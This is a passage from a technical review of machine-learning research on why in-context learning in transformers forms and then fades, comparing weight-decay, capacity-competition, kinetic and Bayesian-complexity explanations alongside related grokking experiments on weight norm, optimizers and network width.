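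Both interpretations of weight decay are decades old. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), Hanson and Pratt studied it in 1988 as a bias towards simpler networks, and in 1992 MacKay proposed a Bayesian method for choosing its strength.

Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a squared norm 200 higher than the other solution. With τ² = 1, the Bayesian learner favors the two equally when 0.01·n = 100, or n = 10,000. Under weight decay, their penalized losses are equal when 0.01 = 100·λ, or λ = 10⁻⁴, which is 1/n. So if complexity means norm, a result that fits one account at a given moment also fits the other.

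The accounts differ in how the balance changes over time. As n grows, the Bayesian learner acts as if λ were shrinking, so its preference between solutions can reverse. Most training runs keep λ fixed, and a fixed λ ranks two finished solutions the same way throughout training. Norm pressure can explain fading only if the later solution has the smaller weight penalty, whereas the Bayesian account with norm as its complexity measure can explain it only if the later solution has the larger norm. A researcher could check this by measuring the norms of the two solutions, but loss and accuracy curves don't show them.

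The equivalence also holds only when the Bayesian account measures complexity by norm. If two weights affect the output only through their product, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and about 100. Both pairs have the same program length and theoretical LLC. A Bayesian account based on either of those measures can therefore make different predictions from norm pressure, and only such an account is a rival explanation.

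### Why slow solutions tend to be large and complex

The kinetic account overlaps with both of these, because a solution that is slow to learn often also has large weights and a long description. The link is exact in a small example, where a single layer of weights has to memorize K random labels, each +1 or −1, for K items. The items are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each item's score is its dot product with the layer's weights.

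For K items, the smallest weights that give every item its correct score have a squared norm of K, because each item adds 1. The labels are random, so describing them takes K bits. Each item supplies 1/K of the average loss, so the time needed to learn its label is proportional to K. Doubling the number of items therefore doubles the squared norm, the description length and the learning time. A rule that copies a label from the context is the same for any K, so none of these quantities grows with K for that rule.

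The three accounts even give similar learning curves here. For squared error with a factor of ½, the fraction of each label that the layer has learned is

- 1/(1 + λK) after full training with weight decay λ
- 1/(1 + K/n) for a Bayesian learner with n samples, if the noise and the prior both have variance 1
- 1 − exp(−t/K) after t steps of plain gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate of 1 and no weight decay

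For K = 1,000 the values are:

| Setting | Weight decay | Bayesian learner | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1/100, n = 100, t = 100 | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| λ = 1/1,000, n = 1,000, t = 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| λ = 1/10,000, n = 10,000, t = 10,000 | 91% | 91% | over 99% |

Training for t steps without weight decay is thus roughly like training to the end with a weight decay of 1/t.

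The kernel machines that Turnbull and Simon studied extend this to in-context regression. A kernel machine has fixed features, each with a number called an eigenvalue. It learns features with large eigenvalues first, and a feature with a small eigenvalue also needs a larger norm to reach a given size. Turnbull and Simon calculate that ridge regression is approximately the part of the memorizing solution made of polynomials up to degree three. The remaining parts have higher degrees and smaller eigenvalues. The same eigenvalues therefore make the memorizing solution slower to learn, larger in norm and more complex than ridge regression.

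Simpler solutions don't always form faster. An induction head implements a simple rule, but it can take a long time to form because several parts must be in place before any of them helps much. In grokking, the simpler solution arrives late. Cases like these are valuable because they separate learning speed from simplicity.

### What fitted parameters can absorb

A formula with adjustable numbers can match a delay without identifying its cause. Wurgaft and colleagues fit three: γ and p set how fast evidence accumulates, and q sets how heavily complexity counts. For a single run, adjusting γ alone can match any crossover time. If an intervention makes the crossover happen ten times later and p = 0.5, dividing γ by about 3.2 reproduces the delay, whether the intervention acted on speed, norm or competition.

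Their evidence is much stronger than a fit to one run. The same three numbers must fit 11 runs, with K between 4 and 4,096, at many points in training. They fitted on 80% of this grid, held out the other 20%, and report close agreement on both. Over all the regression settings, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method fits a separate mixing weight for every combination of training time and K, which would take more than 900 numbers for many of their grids.

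This is better evidence for how a network's behaviour changes than for why. The reserved points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they test how the formula depends on K and training time, with everything else about the network held constant. When Wurgaft and colleagues changed the width of the MLP layers, they fitted q again and interpreted its new value as a change in how much the network penalizes complexity. If q had moved the other way, they could have interpreted it in the same way.

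In three classification settings, the compressed programs for the two predictors had nearly the same size, but the network clearly favoured memorization when K was small. Wurgaft and colleagues also multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five, by hand, and the fit improved. They do show that the exponents are necessary. Without q, the formula penalizes complexity too sharply, and without p, it predicts memorization too early. But these comparisons are only with reduced versions of the same formula. Comparing it with a kinetic formula that has three free numbers and is fitted to the same grid would be a harder test.

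Their prior is also defined broadly, as the preference of the whole training pipeline, including both the architecture and the learning algorithm. Weight decay, a slow MLP and a shared attention head could all count as parts of it. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their account leaves open how training produces the trade-off. With so broad a prior, their account can't conflict with the other three, so an experiment needs a narrower version, such as one in which the researcher measures complexity independently.

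### Changes that move several causes at once

Raising K is the easiest intervention, but its results are among the hardest to interpret because it changes both gaps in the Bayesian formula and also slows memorization by making each task appear less often. In the Omniglot task, for example, when the number of characters rises from 1,600 to 12,800, the network sees each character one-eighth as often.

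In the Bayesian formula with p = 0.5, doubling the complexity gap while halving the loss gap delays the crossover sixteenfold. Quadrupling the complexity gap alone would cause the same delay, as would dividing γ by four, a change that belongs more naturally to the kinetic account. We therefore can't tell from the delay which of these changes occurred.

Setting λ to zero removes the weight penalty from the objective, but gradient descent can still favor solutions with small weights. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (5, 0), with a squared norm of 25. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) always moves in the direction (1, 2), so it stops at (1, 2), with a squared norm of 5, the smallest of any solution.

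Researchers call this implicit regularization. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) cites 2017–2019 work on it by Neyshabur, Gunasekar and Arora as theoretical background. The kind of preference and its strength depend on the optimizer, the starting weights and the architecture. Adam, the optimizer that Singh and colleagues used, rescales the step for each weight, so it can settle on a different solution from plain gradient descent.

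If a solution still fades without weight decay (λ = 0), then weight decay is not necessary for fading, but some other pressure on the weights could still be the cause. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found a transient ability in networks trained without weight decay, and ruled out only "explicit regularization" as its cause.

### What a discriminating experiment needs

A useful experiment starts with an intervention for which at least two explanations predict different outcomes. The researcher has to state each prediction before the run. If an explanation has fitted parameters, the researcher should fit them on unmodified runs and use the same values to predict the modified run.

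The researcher should also measure the supposed causes directly. In regression, they can calculate the loss gap from the two predictors and measure the memorization time by training a separate MLP on the same pairs, as Nguyen and Reddy did. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) is a good template from the study of grokking. It compares two predictions of the model size at which grokking begins, one based on where the measured times for memorization and generalization cross and the other on the network's storage capacity. The comparison covers seven strengths of weight decay, including zero, which is the most informative setting. However, only 19 of the 42 combinations of dataset and weight decay gave a usable comparison, and only two of those had zero decay.

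An intervention at the first training step can change both how in-context learning (ICL) forms and how it fades, whereas one made after ICL has formed affects only the fading. Runs must be long enough to distinguish ICL that lasts from ICL that fades later. Several random seeds are necessary because small differences in the starting weights can change the timing a lot, so a twofold difference in timing between two single runs may be chance.

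Three of the interventions in the table need some explanation.

A wider MLP could reduce the norm of the memorizing solution. Splitting one weight of 1 into four weights of 0.25 with the same combined effect cuts the squared norm from 1 to 0.25.

Altering the statistics means keeping K fixed but choosing tasks whose overall distribution is closer to normal. Turnbull and Simon's theory implies that this leaves less for the higher-degree components to learn.

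Freezing means waiting until ICL has formed, then fixing the weights that only ICL uses and training the rest. In the toy model of capacity competition, with μ = α = 0.1 and list a frozen, the loss is lowest when CIWL is only half formed, so memorization should stall. In the kinetic model, memorization should continue, but slowly.

Entries in the table refer to the crossover time unless they name something else. "No commitment" means that the account doesn't fix a direction.

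| Intervention | Norm pressure | Capacity competition | Kinetic | Bayesian complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ set to zero | The transient solution stays | The switch still happens; no commitment on timing | Same order of appearance; no commitment on fading | The switch still happens; earlier if complexity means norm |
| Wider residual stream | No commitment | Weaker fading, if the solutions compete for the stream | No commitment, unless learning speeds change | No commitment, unless measured complexity changes |
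| Wider MLP | Earlier, if memorization then needs a smaller norm | Weaker fading, if the MLP is the shared part; otherwise no commitment | Earlier, if memorization speeds up | Earlier, if width makes the complex solution cheaper; no commitment from program length |
| More tasks | Later | Later | Later | Later |
| Same number of tasks, statistics closer to normal | No commitment | No change, since there is as much to store | Later, if memorization slows | Later, if the loss gap shrinks; otherwise no change under program length |
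| ICL subcircuit frozen after it forms | ICL stays and memorization grows beside it | ICL stays and memorization stalls partway | ICL stays and memorization continues slowly | No commitment |
| Complexity (LLC) measured during training | No commitment on the LLC; the norm of the ICL weights falls | No commitment | No commitment | The LLC rises as the complex solution takes over |

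## Removing, adding and relocating weight decay

If weight decay makes in-context learning (ICL) fade, then ICL should last in a network trained without it. Two groups have tested versions of this idea, and their results seem to conflict. In the 12-layer transformers that Singh and colleagues trained in 2023, ICL faded without weight decay and lasted with a moderate amount. In Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer, ICL faded only when they put more weight decay on the attention head than on the MLP. Differences in which layers had weight decay explain much of the conflict, but the results still disagree for networks trained without any.

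### Weight decay on the whole network

Singh and colleagues kept their default Omniglot task and varied the weight decay strength, λ. They added the squared size of the weights to the loss, excluding the parameters of batch normalization, a step in the image encoder that rescales its signals. They again ran each setting with two random seeds.

As λ rose from zero, in-context learning (ICL) accuracy declined more slowly and then not at all, at least within the length of the runs. At some of these settings, accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) test rose slightly and then fell back, so IWL became the transient ability. Above λ = 0.0001, ICL faded again, but IWL accuracy stayed at zero.

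Singh and colleagues conclude that the ICL solution has a lower norm than the IWL solution. If so, norm pressure can't explain why ICL fades in this network, because it would favor ICL over the IWL solution that replaces it. But they inferred the norms from the network's behaviour rather than measuring them. Weight decay could also have protected ICL by slowing memorization, whatever the final norms of the two solutions.

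The paper doesn't report flip scores for this sweep, so it can't rule out that a network with weight decay keeps passing the ICL test while context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) determines most of its answers.

The fading at weight decays above 0.0001 needs a separate explanation, because pure memorization didn't take over. Singh and colleagues call these networks over-regularized. In the norm-pressure formula w = W(c/λ), a large λ weakens ICL even when memorization has removed none of the loss. With c = 1, the strength w is 5.25 at λ = 0.001 and 1.75 at λ = 0.1. These values don't apply to a 12-layer network, but the same effect could occur there. That effect wouldn't explain why ICL forms before it fades.

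### Weight decay on the attention head

Nguyen and Reddy trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, using a learning rate of 0.01 and a default weight decay of 10⁻¹⁰. At those settings, weight decay shrinks a weight by one part in 10¹² per step. Over 450,000 steps, roughly the length of their runs near the task-diversity threshold, it removes less than a millionth of the weight, so the default in practice amounts to training without weight decay.

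To make in-context learning (ICL) fade sooner in the minimal model, they raised the weight decay λ to 10⁻³ on the head's two parameters, w and β. On its own, this penalty would shrink w to about a third of its size in 100,000 steps.

Nguyen and Reddy also varied λ on the attention layer of the full one-layer transformer. For each run, they recorded the first step at which ICL accuracy had dropped to 90% after reaching 99%. This drop came sooner with more weight decay. In some runs, ICL didn't fade before training ended. In others, the network never acquired ICL, which they attribute to excessive weight decay. They don't state how many seeds the sweep used.

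This sweep is the clearest evidence that a penalty can cause ICL to fade. The link between the penalty's strength and when ICL fades also fits the paper's formula, in which ICL ends roughly when the loss left by memorization, c, has fallen to λ. When λ is larger, c has less far to fall. But the sweep penalizes only one of the two competing solutions, so it can't show what an equal penalty on both would do.

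### Moving the penalty between layers

Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to only one group of layers at a time in the 12-layer network: the attention layers, the MLP layers or the ResNet, a standard image-recognition network that serves as the image encoder. ICL still faded with decay on the attention layers alone, but it faded less with decay on the MLP or ResNet layers. The paper doesn't give λ for these runs.

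Their explanation draws on earlier work suggesting that MLP layers store facts. Penalizing the weights in those layers makes memorization harder, so ICL faces less competition. The encoder can also contribute to memorization. It was trained together with the transformer, so it could produce similar representations for different drawings of the same character.

These results agree with Nguyen and Reddy's two-part model. As described earlier, if both parts have a penalty, the model settles at w = ρφ, where φ is the memorized score and ρ is the penalty on memorization relative to that on ICL. Decay on attention alone makes ρ = 0, so the model ends up memorizing. Decay on the MLP alone penalizes only φ, so the model ends up using ICL. With equal decay everywhere, the result depends on how much weight each solution needs.

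| Where weight decay acts | 12-layer network, Singh and colleagues | One-layer network, Nguyen and Reddy | Two-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, or almost nowhere | ICL fades | ICL stays | ICL stays |
| All layers, moderate strength | ICL stays | No result reported | Depends on ρ |
| Attention only, or mostly | ICL fades | ICL fades | ICL fades |
| MLP only | ICL fades less | No result reported | ICL stays |

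The networks' results clearly differ only in the first row. Nguyen and Reddy call the 2023 observations puzzling and suggest that a single λ affects several subcircuits in ways that are hard to separate. For example, the head's output may pass through the MLP before it reaches the final score. Decay on the MLP would then slow both ICL and memorization.

The selective runs are less useful for choosing between the four explanations because three of them imply that hindering memorization should help ICL. In the kinetic account, the hindrance slows memorization, and in the capacity account, it weakens ICL's competitor. In the Bayesian account, a penalty on the MLP acts like a prior against stored labels.

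The encoder result is also hard to interpret as an effect of weight norm. If batch normalization follows a layer, halving that layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but makes each later update larger relative to the weights, so the layer learns faster. Weight decay on the encoder may have worked partly by changing the encoder's effective learning rate.

### ICL that fades with no penalty

The 2023 sweep of 12-layer networks included a setting without weight decay (λ = 0), and ICL faded there too, which shows that ICL can fade without an explicit penalty. In 2025, Singh and colleagues saw fading again in a two-layer network of attention heads, trained with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They report no weight decay in this setup. Changing the random seed for the starting weights shifted the timing but not the general pattern.

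Gradient descent can still favour small weights when λ is zero, but the result from the 12-layer network suggests that this hidden preference did not make ICL fade. An explicit penalty should have strengthened the preference and made ICL fade sooner, but it had the opposite effect. Hidden norm pressure could still explain the fading, but only if it acts on something other than the sum of squared weights, such as a different measure of size.

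The data are one likely reason ICL lasted in the one-layer network when the penalty was negligible. Nguyen and Reddy's query is an exact copy of an item in the context, so a sharply focused attention head can match it almost perfectly. In the Omniglot task, the context normally contains a different drawing of the same character, which is harder to match. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that this imperfect match leaves ICL with a slightly higher loss, and that IWL can remove the difference. In their later experiments with identical drawings, ICL persisted, which supports the idea.

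The optimizer may matter too. In the one-layer network, memorization slows sharply once ICL has formed, because the gradients shrink with the loss. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so its steps would stay about the same size even if every gradient became 100 times smaller. With Adam, memorization could therefore continue at close to its original speed in Singh and colleagues' networks, while it nearly stops under plain gradient descent. A one-layer run that appears to keep ICL forever may lose it after far more steps.

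### Weight decay in grokking

The norm account has its strongest support in grokking. *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) describes competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. Weight decay then shifts the network towards the generalizing circuit, which is more efficient, meaning that it can produce large scores for the correct answers with smaller weights.

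According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), the Omnigrok work by Liu and colleagues holds that networks generalize in a region of moderate weight norm and that weight decay moves them there. If decay is the only force on the weights, the norm shrinks exponentially and the time needed to reach that region is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient.

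*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) supports the link with λ in a large sweep. It trained 210 small transformers on addition modulo 97, using 13 values of λ with 10 to 30 seeds each. The chance of grokking reached one half at about λ = 0.016. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.0, about 90% to 100% of runs grokked, and the time to grok fell from 1,090 to 83 passes through the data. At λ = 10, the heads collapsed to identical attention patterns, and, as in the ICL sweep, too much decay destroyed the ability that moderate decay had protected.

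The threshold isn't sharp. In a separate experiment by Verma, all ten unmodified runs at λ = 0.015 grokked, although the fitted curve gives them about an even chance. Verma also tested four arithmetic operations in two model sizes, and the share of runs that grokked rose from 7 of 40 at λ = 0.003 to 40 of 40 at 0.07. Networks without attention also needed weight decay, with thresholds between 0.014 and 0.051.

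The same value of λ has different effects in these experiments. Verma used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly. In the 2023 ICL sweep, the penalty was part of the loss, so Adam rescaled it along with the other gradients. The effect of λ also depends on the learning rate. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 1,890 small transformers, covering every combination of 42 learning rates and 45 decay strengths. It describes the boundary between memorizing and grokking with a curve on which learning rate times λ is constant. That product is the fraction by which decay shrinks a weight at each step of plain gradient descent.

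The weight norm usually falls before these networks generalize. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked it in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a clear delay between memorizing and generalizing, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. How fast the norm fell predicted the time to grok, but its size when memorization finished did not. This is a correlation, and a setting that shrinks the weights faster may also speed up learning in other ways. Training settings can also distort comparisons between architectures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that most of the apparent gap between transformers and MLPs came from differences in optimizer and regularization.

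### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues used circuit efficiency to predict a reversal they named ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing and its accuracy on unseen examples drops. They expected this when training continues on a dataset below a critical size, and they observed it.

The reasoning is that a memorizing circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a general rule needs the same weight for any number of examples. The single layer described earlier memorizes K random labels with a squared norm of K. If a general rule has a squared norm of 1,000 and fits the data equally well, weight decay favours the rule for 5,000 examples and memorization for 200. The two penalties are equal at 1,000 examples. Changing λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it changes the speed of the switch but not this threshold.

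Ungrokking resembles the loss of ICL in that a general solution gives way to a memorizing one. The norm-pressure account in effect treats the loss of ICL as ungrokking without a change in the data. This requires that memorizing K labels take a smaller weight norm than ICL. The whole-network sweep suggests that, with 1,600 characters, memorizing takes a larger norm. For a small enough K, memorizing could take the smaller norm, and weight decay would then hasten the loss of ICL.

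Networks can also lose a grokked solution without any change in the data. When Verma extended 20 runs to 20,000 passes, four lost their accuracy on unseen examples. None of the five runs with weight decay λ = 0.1 did, compared with one of five at 0.5, two of five at 1.0 and one of five at 2.0. With five seeds per value, this is only weak evidence that strong decay makes networks more likely to lose the solution.

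### Holding the norm fixed

Changing λ changes the norm, but also other parts of training. Truong and colleagues therefore controlled the norm directly. They trained a two-layer MLP on modular addition with AdamW, first without controlling the norm, using 12 to 16 seeds. For addition modulo 59, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 55. This value changed by only 1% to 2% as the share of examples used for training varied between 30% and 65%. It changed more with weight decay and was about 49 for λ = 3 and 63 for λ = 0.3.

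This could mean that the network has to reach a particular norm before it can generalize. To test that, they rescaled the weights after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple R of its value in the free runs. The network grokked at every norm at which they held it. For R between 0.85 and 1.15, the time to grok followed

T ∝ exp(7.5·R)

Holding the norm 10% higher thus made grokking take about 2.1 times as long. The exponent was about 15 in a small attention model without LayerNorm (a step that rescales each position's vector to a standard size), which corresponds to a delay about 4.5 times as long for the same increase. At higher norms, the delay grew more slowly than the formula implies.

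The norm therefore determines how quickly the network switches circuits, but the switch doesn't require a particular norm. A run that seems to have failed because its norm was too high may only have stopped too early. This is compatible with circuit efficiency, because a network with a fixed norm can still lower its loss by moving to a circuit that produces larger scores from the same amount of weight. If the norm is large, the memorizing circuit already has a very low loss, so switching can reduce it only slightly.

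When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, between memorization and grokking, the time to grok stayed within about 15% of the unmodified run because the optimizer restored the weight norm. The time to grok changed by more only when they kept the norm away from its natural value.

That helps explain an experiment by Verma, who compared three groups of ten seeds at two values of λ. One group trained normally. At the same point partway through training, Verma reset two of the eight attention heads to random values in the second group and clipped the total weight norm once in the third. All completed runs in the three groups grokked. Resetting the heads reduced how much their attention patterns later differed from one another. Clipping had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

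Verma concludes that this specialization depends on the structure of the heads, not the size of the weights. The result provides little evidence about whether weight decay causes grokking, because every group kept the same decay and the clip happened only once. Verma's transformer also uses LayerNorm. Truong and colleagues found that LayerNorm alters their delay law, since it loosens the link between the size of the weights and the network's output. They also found that the delay didn't fully carry over to sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few of the input bits.

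### Grokking without weight decay

Several experiments have produced grokking without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes an MLP that grokked at λ = 0 while its weight norm kept rising, but its accuracy on unseen examples later collapsed. With a small weight decay of 0.01, the same network's accuracy reached a stable plateau and its norm fell or levelled off. This closely matches the 2023 ICL results, in which in-context learning also appeared and then disappeared without weight decay, while a small penalty preserved it.

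Truong and colleagues review other cases. Golechha saw grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the weight norm grew. Notsawo and colleagues induced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the ordinary norm often grew while the network generalized. They also found that greater depth could produce grokking without an explicit penalty. Lyle and colleagues attribute the transition to the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the weights. On this account, a falling norm would speed up grokking by raising that rate.

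So a low total norm isn't necessary for generalization. Truong and colleagues accordingly say that the norm controls the timing only in networks where it also sets the scale of the outputs.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks often fail to grok without regularization because of rounding errors. A network that has memorized its training set can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. Eventually rounding errors make the calculation that turns scores into probabilities too inaccurate, and learning stops. In 32-bit arithmetic, this can happen when the correct answer's score leads by about 17, because adding exp(−17) to 1 gives exactly 1 after rounding. When they prevented these errors, networks grokked without regularization.

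Experiments on in-context learning (ICL) also need to check for rounding errors. If a network trained without weight decay stops changing, rounding errors may be the cause, in which case the plateau wouldn't show which solution training tends to produce.

### Moving the penalty in time

Experiments can also apply weight decay during only part of training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* tests this in transformers that can either memorize a task or learn a rule that extends to new cases. With a constant decay strength of λ = 0.001 over all 20,000 training steps, accuracy on new cases was about 91%, compared with 15% (chance level) without decay. The paper also tests λ = 0.004 applied for only 5,000 steps, which gives the same total λ summed over training.

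Weight decay applied only during the first 5,000 steps had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 15%. Applying it in a window that began anywhere from step 2,500 to step 12,500 worked as well as applying it throughout training. The total amount of weight decay therefore isn't enough to predict its effect. The pattern may depend on the task, though, since Verma describes work by Ali (2026) that found a critical window on compositional tasks, which combine several simpler steps, but not on modular arithmetic.

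An experimenter could switch weight decay on or off once ICL has formed. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, removing decay from the head at that point should stop ICL from fading, and restoring it should start the fading again. In the 12-layer network, removing decay from a run that has kept ICL should let ICL fade. If ICL still lasted after much more training, the early weight decay must have changed which solution the network could reach.

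### Measuring which solution has the smaller norm

The most direct way to settle the sign conflict is to compare the norms of the two solutions. A researcher could train one network on data that only ICL can solve and another on data that only IWL can solve. Singh and colleagues already built both kinds of data to study the effect of width. The two networks need to have the same loss on ordinary training sequences when their norms are compared, because a network can often reduce its loss just by scaling up its weights.

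Suppose the ICL network has a squared norm of 400 and the IWL network has 900, both at a loss of 0.01. With λ = 0.0001, their penalties are 0.02 and 0.045. Weight decay favours ICL by 0.025, which is more than the entire remaining loss. If the norms were swapped, the same λ would push the network towards IWL. The measurement should cover K from a few hundred labels to many thousands, to find the K at which the order reverses. It should also record the norm separately for the attention, MLP and encoder layers, and leave out changes in scale that a normalization step cancels.

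A second experiment would apply the norm-holding method of Truong and colleagues to ICL. Once ICL has formed, the researcher would hold the norm of the attention weights fixed and continue training. If norm pressure works by shrinking the head's weights, ICL should fade more slowly or not at all. If ICL fades at the usual speed, the shrinking of the weights is not the cause.

Settling the remaining disagreement, about networks with no penalty, requires varying both the data and the optimizer. One could train the one-layer network at λ = 0 with plain gradient descent and with Adam, using exact copies and noisy copies for each. If ICL fades only with noisy copies, its higher loss is responsible. If it fades only with Adam, the original runs were probably too short for memorization to catch up. If it persists in all four cases, the explanation must lie in the larger networks.

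## Changing the width and depth of the network

Making the network larger gives it more weights, so it tests the capacity-competition account more directly than changing weight decay, which changes only the penalty on each weight. If in-context learning (ICL) and memorization displace each other because they need the same limited parts of a network, a larger network should be able to keep both.

The prediction depends on which part of the network is enlarged. A wider residual stream gives every layer more space to write to. A wider MLP adds weights that can store labels or tasks, but its output still passes through a stream of the same width. Extra layers add storage and computation steps, also without widening the stream. Researchers have varied all three, with mixed results.

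### A wider residual stream

Singh and colleagues trained their Omniglot network at several embedding widths (the default is 64). Wider networks reached higher peak accuracy on in-context learning (ICL), and that accuracy then declined more gradually. They also did better on the test of in-weights learning (IWL). The capacity account predicts gains in both abilities, but the extra width only postponed the loss of ICL.

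ICL might last longer in wide networks simply because width makes a network better at ICL. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on ICL-only data, with sequences like those in the ICL test, and others on IWL-only data, with sequences like those in the IWL test. Extra width consistently helped the networks that had to memorize, but not the ones that had to use the context. They conclude that ICL probably lasted longer in wide networks because it faced less competition, not because it was stronger on its own.

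The control makes the main result more surprising. Wider networks were better at memorization, which competes with ICL, and this alone should make ICL fade sooner. An explanation based only on how fast the two are learned therefore predicts the opposite of the main result, so something else in the wider networks must more than offset the better memorization.

Less competition could be the explanation, but the controls don't rule out others. The ICL-only task is easier than the ICL needed in ordinary training because it has two labels instead of 1,600. A stream of 64 numbers can't give 1,600 labels fully separate directions. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.125 for m = 64 and 0.06 for m = 256. Copying one of 1,600 labels could therefore be cleaner in a wider stream, and a network that only copies 0 or 1 wouldn't show this benefit. Cleaner copying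 would lower the loss that remains when the network uses ICL, so the network would gain less by memorizing.

The kinetic account can also explain the result if width strengthens ICL in the full task, because stronger ICL leaves less loss to drive memorization. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, raising the strength of ICL, w, from 3 to 4 slows memorization by a factor of about 2.7. The higher ICL peaks in wide networks fit this explanation about as well as they fit reduced competition.

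The training schedule may exaggerate the effect. The learning rate peaked at step 4,000 and then fell with the inverse square root of the step number, so by step 5 × 10⁷ it was about 110 times smaller. Under this schedule, the total distance the weights can travel grows roughly as √t. If a wide network's weights have to travel 1.5 times as far before it loses ICL, it needs 2.25 times as many steps, so its decay slope looks much gentler.

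The toy model of capacity competition predicts slower fading instead of permanent ICL. Once context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is complete in that model, only the competition term remains. That term equals αu² when the list that serves ICL is at a fraction u of its target, and gradient descent shrinks u at a rate proportional to α. Halving α doubles the time ICL takes to fade, but u still goes to zero.

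The width experiment is therefore consistent with reduced competition, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. A stronger test would measure which directions in the residual stream each solution uses, and whether they overlap less in wide networks. It would also include flip scores, since a gentler slope on the ICL test doesn't guarantee a later crossover.

### Wider MLP layers

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the MLP layers and kept the residual stream at a width of 64. The MLPs had 32, 256 or 512 units, which is 0.5, 4 or 8 times the width of the stream. Widening them moved the boundary between memorizing and generalizing up, so networks with wider MLPs ended up memorizing at numbers of tasks where narrower ones still generalized.

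The fitted exponent q, which sets the weight of complexity in their formula, fell as the MLP grew, a decline Wurgaft and colleagues describe as exponential. They suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. For example, if the memorizing program takes 1,000,000 bits and the length of the generalizing program is negligible, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.4 divides the complexity term by about 4. With p = 0.5, the crossover then comes about 16 times sooner.

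A wider MLP also learns faster, as explained below, so the fitted drop in q might reflect a change in speed. Fitting across the grid of tasks partly guards against this, because a uniform speed-up would raise γ and bring the crossover forward by the same factor for every K. A lower q has a larger effect when K is large, because the memorizing program is then longer. With a program of 10,000 bits, the same change in q brings the crossover forward by a factor of about 6 instead of 16. A drop in q is therefore evidence that width helped most on the tasks with the most to memorize.

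A storage limit would have much the same effect as a preference for simple solutions, though, so this isn't evidence of such a preference. In the regression task, a table of K tasks holds 8K numbers, or 32,768 for K = 4,096. An MLP layer with 32 units between a stream of 64 and back has about 4,096 weights, and one with 512 units has about 65,500. The number of weights is only a rough guide to storage, and several layers can share a table, but a network with narrow MLPs may well be unable to store the largest tables. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no separate term for storage, so a lack of it would appear as a heavier penalty on complexity. Nguyen and Reddy found that speed, not storage, limited memorization in their network, but that may not hold for an MLP with 32 units.

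The evidence for an exponential shape also comes from few widths. Each setting used at most three, and many decreasing curves besides an exponential would pass close to three points. The compressed programs used to measure complexity don't change with the MLP's width, so the whole effect of width has to appear in the fitted numbers.

The two width results need not conflict. A wider stream could let ICL and memorization coexist by reducing the interference between them, while a wider MLP gives memorization more storage without reducing that interference. The selective weight-decay runs are consistent with this explanation, since penalizing the MLP layers weakened memorization and helped ICL. If widening the stream helps preserve ICL and widening the MLP makes it more likely to fade, the effect of widening the whole network depends on whether stream or MLP capacity was scarce.

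### When the stream and the MLP grow together

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports a width sweep that seems to contradict the Omniglot result. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on random sequences from Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A table of transition probabilities defines each chain. Before training, they drew K tables, with K between 4 and 2,048, and each 512-symbol training sequence followed one of them.

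A network can memorize the K tables and work out from the context which one applies, or it can estimate the table from scratch by counting the transitions in the context, which also works for tables it has never seen. Park and colleagues describe two versions of each approach. One uses only how often each symbol appears, and the other uses the transitions. At K = 64, their baseline network learned to count transitions and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly switched to the memorized tables.

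When Park and colleagues widened the embedding from 64 to 256, the network needed 1,024 tasks instead of 64 before transition counting appeared. They saw no reason why a wider network couldn't count transitions, so they inferred that the memorizing solutions appear relatively faster in a bigger network and get in the way of the general one. They add that a bigger network has more weights in which to store the memorized tables. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

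The comparison also depends on how long each network trains. Park and colleagues gave every network the same estimated amount of computation, which is proportional to the number of training tokens times the number of weights. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the network of width 256 trained for about one sixteenth as many steps as the network of width 64. Across seven widths from 32 to 256, the smaller networks learned the general solution more readily.

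When they instead trained every network for 10,000 steps, the result reversed, and the wider networks generalized better. They attribute this to large networks learning faster, and argue that the same confound explains an earlier finding by Kirsch and colleagues that larger transformers develop more general ICL.

Comparing networks at equal computation is sensible when the computing budget is fixed, but it can affect whether the general solution appears and fades. It gives a narrow network many more steps in which to form that solution and then lose it. Comparing networks at equal steps may measure a narrow network before it has formed either solution. Still, wide networks memorized more in far fewer steps, which shows that width strongly helped memorization in this task. Neither comparison shows how long the general solution lasts once it has formed.

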